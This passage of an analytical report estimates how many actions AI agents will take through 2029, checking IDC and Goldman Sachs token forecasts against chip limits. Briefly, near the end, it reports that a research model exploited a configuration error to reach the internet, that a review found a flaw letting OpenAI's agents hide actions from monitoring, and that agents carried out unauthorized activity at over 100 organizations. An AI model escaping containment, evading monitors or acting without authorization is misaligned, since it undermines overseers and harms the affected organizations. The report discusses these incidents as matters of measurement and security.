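IDC's figure doesn't make sense as a count of single tokens. China alone reportedly processed 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, so IDC's figure for all the world's agents three years later would be less than 1% of China's volume. The implied cost per million tokens would also be higher than the $30 OpenAI charged for a million output tokens from GPT-5.5.

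Model calls are a more natural match for 17 units per action, but at 0.005 cents per call, the price would have to fall about 1,800-fold from the 9 cents in TraceLab. A thousand tokens fits best as the unit. Each action would then use 17,000 tokens, near the bottom of the measured range, and the price per million tokens would fall about 15-fold, from TraceLab's 73 cents to 5 cents. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) reports that the cost of processing a token is falling 60% to 70% a year, or 16- to 37-fold over three years.

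Still, IDC's documents don't support that reading. The IDC slide deck *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) labels the figure "Tokens/day (3.7 T)" and defines a TeraToken as a trillion "tokens/calls".

Another IDC forecast also contradicts the single-token reading. Cyprus Mail's *Global AI spending set to surge amid new supercycle* (2026) reports from an IDC event in Beijing that the market for models sold as a service will reach 40,000 trillion "token calls" in 2026. The forecast presumably covers China, since its revenue figure is in renminbi. Its total is about 110 trillion a day, or 30 times what the December forecast gives for all agents worldwide in 2029. IDC's token figure is unusable until the company explains the unit.

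### Goldman Sachs and a low starting point

Goldman Sachs expects token consumption to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month. That implies 5 quadrillion a month in 2026. The reported totals for mid-2026 add up to about 19 quadrillion a month, or 8 quadrillion using the lower figure for China. Google alone accounts for 3.2 quadrillion.

The bank's method may explain the difference. Its analysts simulated common uses, such as booking travel and answering calls to a call center, and counted the tokens. A forecast built from selected uses can easily miss video generation, search summaries and repeated cached input. But Goldman Sachs doesn't say what its 2026 volume covers.

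The 2030 forecast of 120 quadrillion a month is only 6.3 times the reported total, which means about 1.6-fold growth a year for four years. If worldwide volume grew as fast as Google's API traffic, it would pass that forecast in autumn 2027.

At least one token forecast is already out of date. The investment research site I/O Fund calculates that Google's annual rate of 38.4 quadrillion tokens in May 2026 was 67% of the computer maker Dell's forecast for 2028, which puts Dell's forecast at about 57 quadrillion a year. The worldwide rate in mid-2026 was already 230 quadrillion, or 97 quadrillion with the lower Chinese total.

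At 52,000 tokens per action, the token volume Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2030 would support 28 trillion actions that year if agents used all the tokens, and 14 trillion if they used half. IDC forecasts 79 trillion actions in 2029. Both forecasts can be right only if an action uses, on average, no more than about 18,000 tokens.

The adoption forecast is at least consistent with 14 trillion actions. Goldman Sachs expects 12% of knowledge workers, or about 120 million of a billion, to use agents in 2030. If their agents took all 14 trillion actions, each worker's agents would take about 460 per working day, close to the lower estimate for today's users of DeepSeek Harness.

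Goldman Sachs expects much slower growth after 2030. It forecasts that 37% of knowledge workers will use agents by 2040. Wccftech reports that token use in 2040 would be 55 times the starting level and 2.3 times the forecast for 2030, which implies growth of about 9% a year over the decade.

### Three paths to 2029

The slow path uses the 1.6-fold yearly growth that would take reported tokens to Goldman Sachs' 2030 figure. The middle path uses 2.6-fold growth, the rate at which the world's AI computing power grew in the year to mid-2026, so agents would keep roughly their present share of that power. The fast path uses the 4.6-fold growth of Google's API traffic. All three paths start from 2.2 trillion total actions and assume that tokens per action stay constant.

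The chip limit starts from the lower estimate of 44 trillion actions a year for chips sold by the end of 2025. Scaling it to the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 gives 68 trillion. If agents can use a quarter of that capacity, with the rest going to training, chat, recommendations and other uses, the limit is 17 trillion. The table multiplies this limit by 2.2 each year, the growth in new computing power that Epoch's investment figures imply.

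| Annual rate at mid-year, trillions of actions | Slow | Middle | Fast | Chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 17 |
| 2027 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 10 | 38 |
| 2028 | 5.6 | 15 | 47 | 83 |
| 2029 | 9 | 39 | 180 | 180 |

Without the limit, the fast path would reach 214 trillion in 2029. With the higher estimate of what chips can do, the limit would not take effect before 2030. IDC's 79 trillion for 2029 falls between the middle and fast paths.

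The limit could also rise more slowly. Expansión's *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez* (2025) reports that Alphabet expected to invest $91 billion to $93 billion in 2025. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that the company expects to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. The 2.2-fold growth in chips assumes that investment rises by 70% every year. At that pace, Alphabet would invest about $980 billion in 2029, nearly twice its current yearly revenue.

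If the chip limit grew only 1.6-fold a year, the fast path would hit it in 2028, at 44 trillion actions, and reach 70 trillion in 2029. IDC's forecast could then come true only if agents became more efficient or used a larger share of the chips.

If the consequential share stays at 0.8%, the three paths lead to about 72 billion, 310 billion and 1.5 trillion consequential actions a year in 2029. The share will probably change, however. If it rose to 2.6% on the middle path, as in the earlier example where refund-like work grows to a fifth of actions, there would be about a trillion. If consequential actions instead grew only 1.5-fold over the three years, as slowly as factory electrification, there would be 27 billion. The kind of work agents take on therefore affects the number of consequential actions more than the difference between the slow and middle paths does.

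### What the 2026 pauses changed

Growth can also stop abruptly. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI, some research continued throughout.

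In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI barred internet access when training restarted.

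These pauses covered OpenAI's own research, so they had little direct effect on the worldwide count. If a laboratory keeps 30,000 agents running, they take about 41 billion actions a year, and stopping all of them for 11 days would remove 1.2 billion. That is 0.06% of the central estimate, far too little to see in any of the data.

A pause in customers' use of tools would matter more. If providers responsible for a third of all actions switched tools off for a month, the year's total would fall by about 3%. Some of that work would only be postponed, since a shop still has to process its refunds.

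Delayed growth can have a larger effect than the missed actions. If a pause sets growth back by *m* months and volume grows by a factor *g* each year, every later figure is lower by a factor of

***g*^(*m*/12)**

A six-month delay would cut the middle path's 2029 figure from 39 trillion to 24 trillion. It would cut the fast path's figure to 100 trillion, and chips would no longer be the limit. An 11-day delay would lower the middle path by only about 3%.

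The security changes may last longer than the pauses. Cutting off internet access doesn't necessarily reduce the number of actions, but it keeps more of them inside OpenAI's own systems, where fewer are consequential. More monitoring also uses chips. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds about 20% to the inference computing it monitors, twice the 10% that Dean assumed for *AI 2027*. If every agent had such a monitor, the chip limit for 2029 would fall from 180 trillion actions to about 150 trillion.

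### Checking someone else's figure

The same checks work on most published totals:

1. Find out what one unit is. Dividing the total by the number of agents and by 365 often helps, as it did with IDC's four actions a day.
2. List whose agents the figure covers. A total may leave out China, consumers, open-weight models or the laboratories' own use.
3. Check the date, and whether the figure is an annual rate or a calendar-year total. At 4.6-fold growth, a figure six months old is less than half the current level.
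4. Make sure the token total and the tokens per action treat cached input in the same way. In TraceLab, mixing the two methods would cause a 22-fold error.
5. Divide spending by actions. A coding agent's tool call costs about 9 cents at list prices, so a figure that implies $3 per action probably counts tasks, and one that implies a hundredth of a cent needs an explanation.
6. Convert the actions back into tokens and compare them with what chips can process. If the actions would need most of the world's chips, either the figure is wrong or its actions are much smaller than today's tool calls.
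7. For consequential actions, ask which test the analyst used, who or what applied the labels, and how often the labels were wrong. A share without error rates could be several times too high or too low.
8. Look at the starting point of any growth rate. TechNode reports that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times more token calls in its first week than Hunyuan 2, which says little about next year's growth.
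9. Ask whether the log could miss actions. In a pilot review reported by The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.
10. Match the accidents to the volume. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Dividing those 100 cases by 18 billion consequential actions would suggest one case in 180 million, but the cases come from one company's agents and the actions from everyone's.
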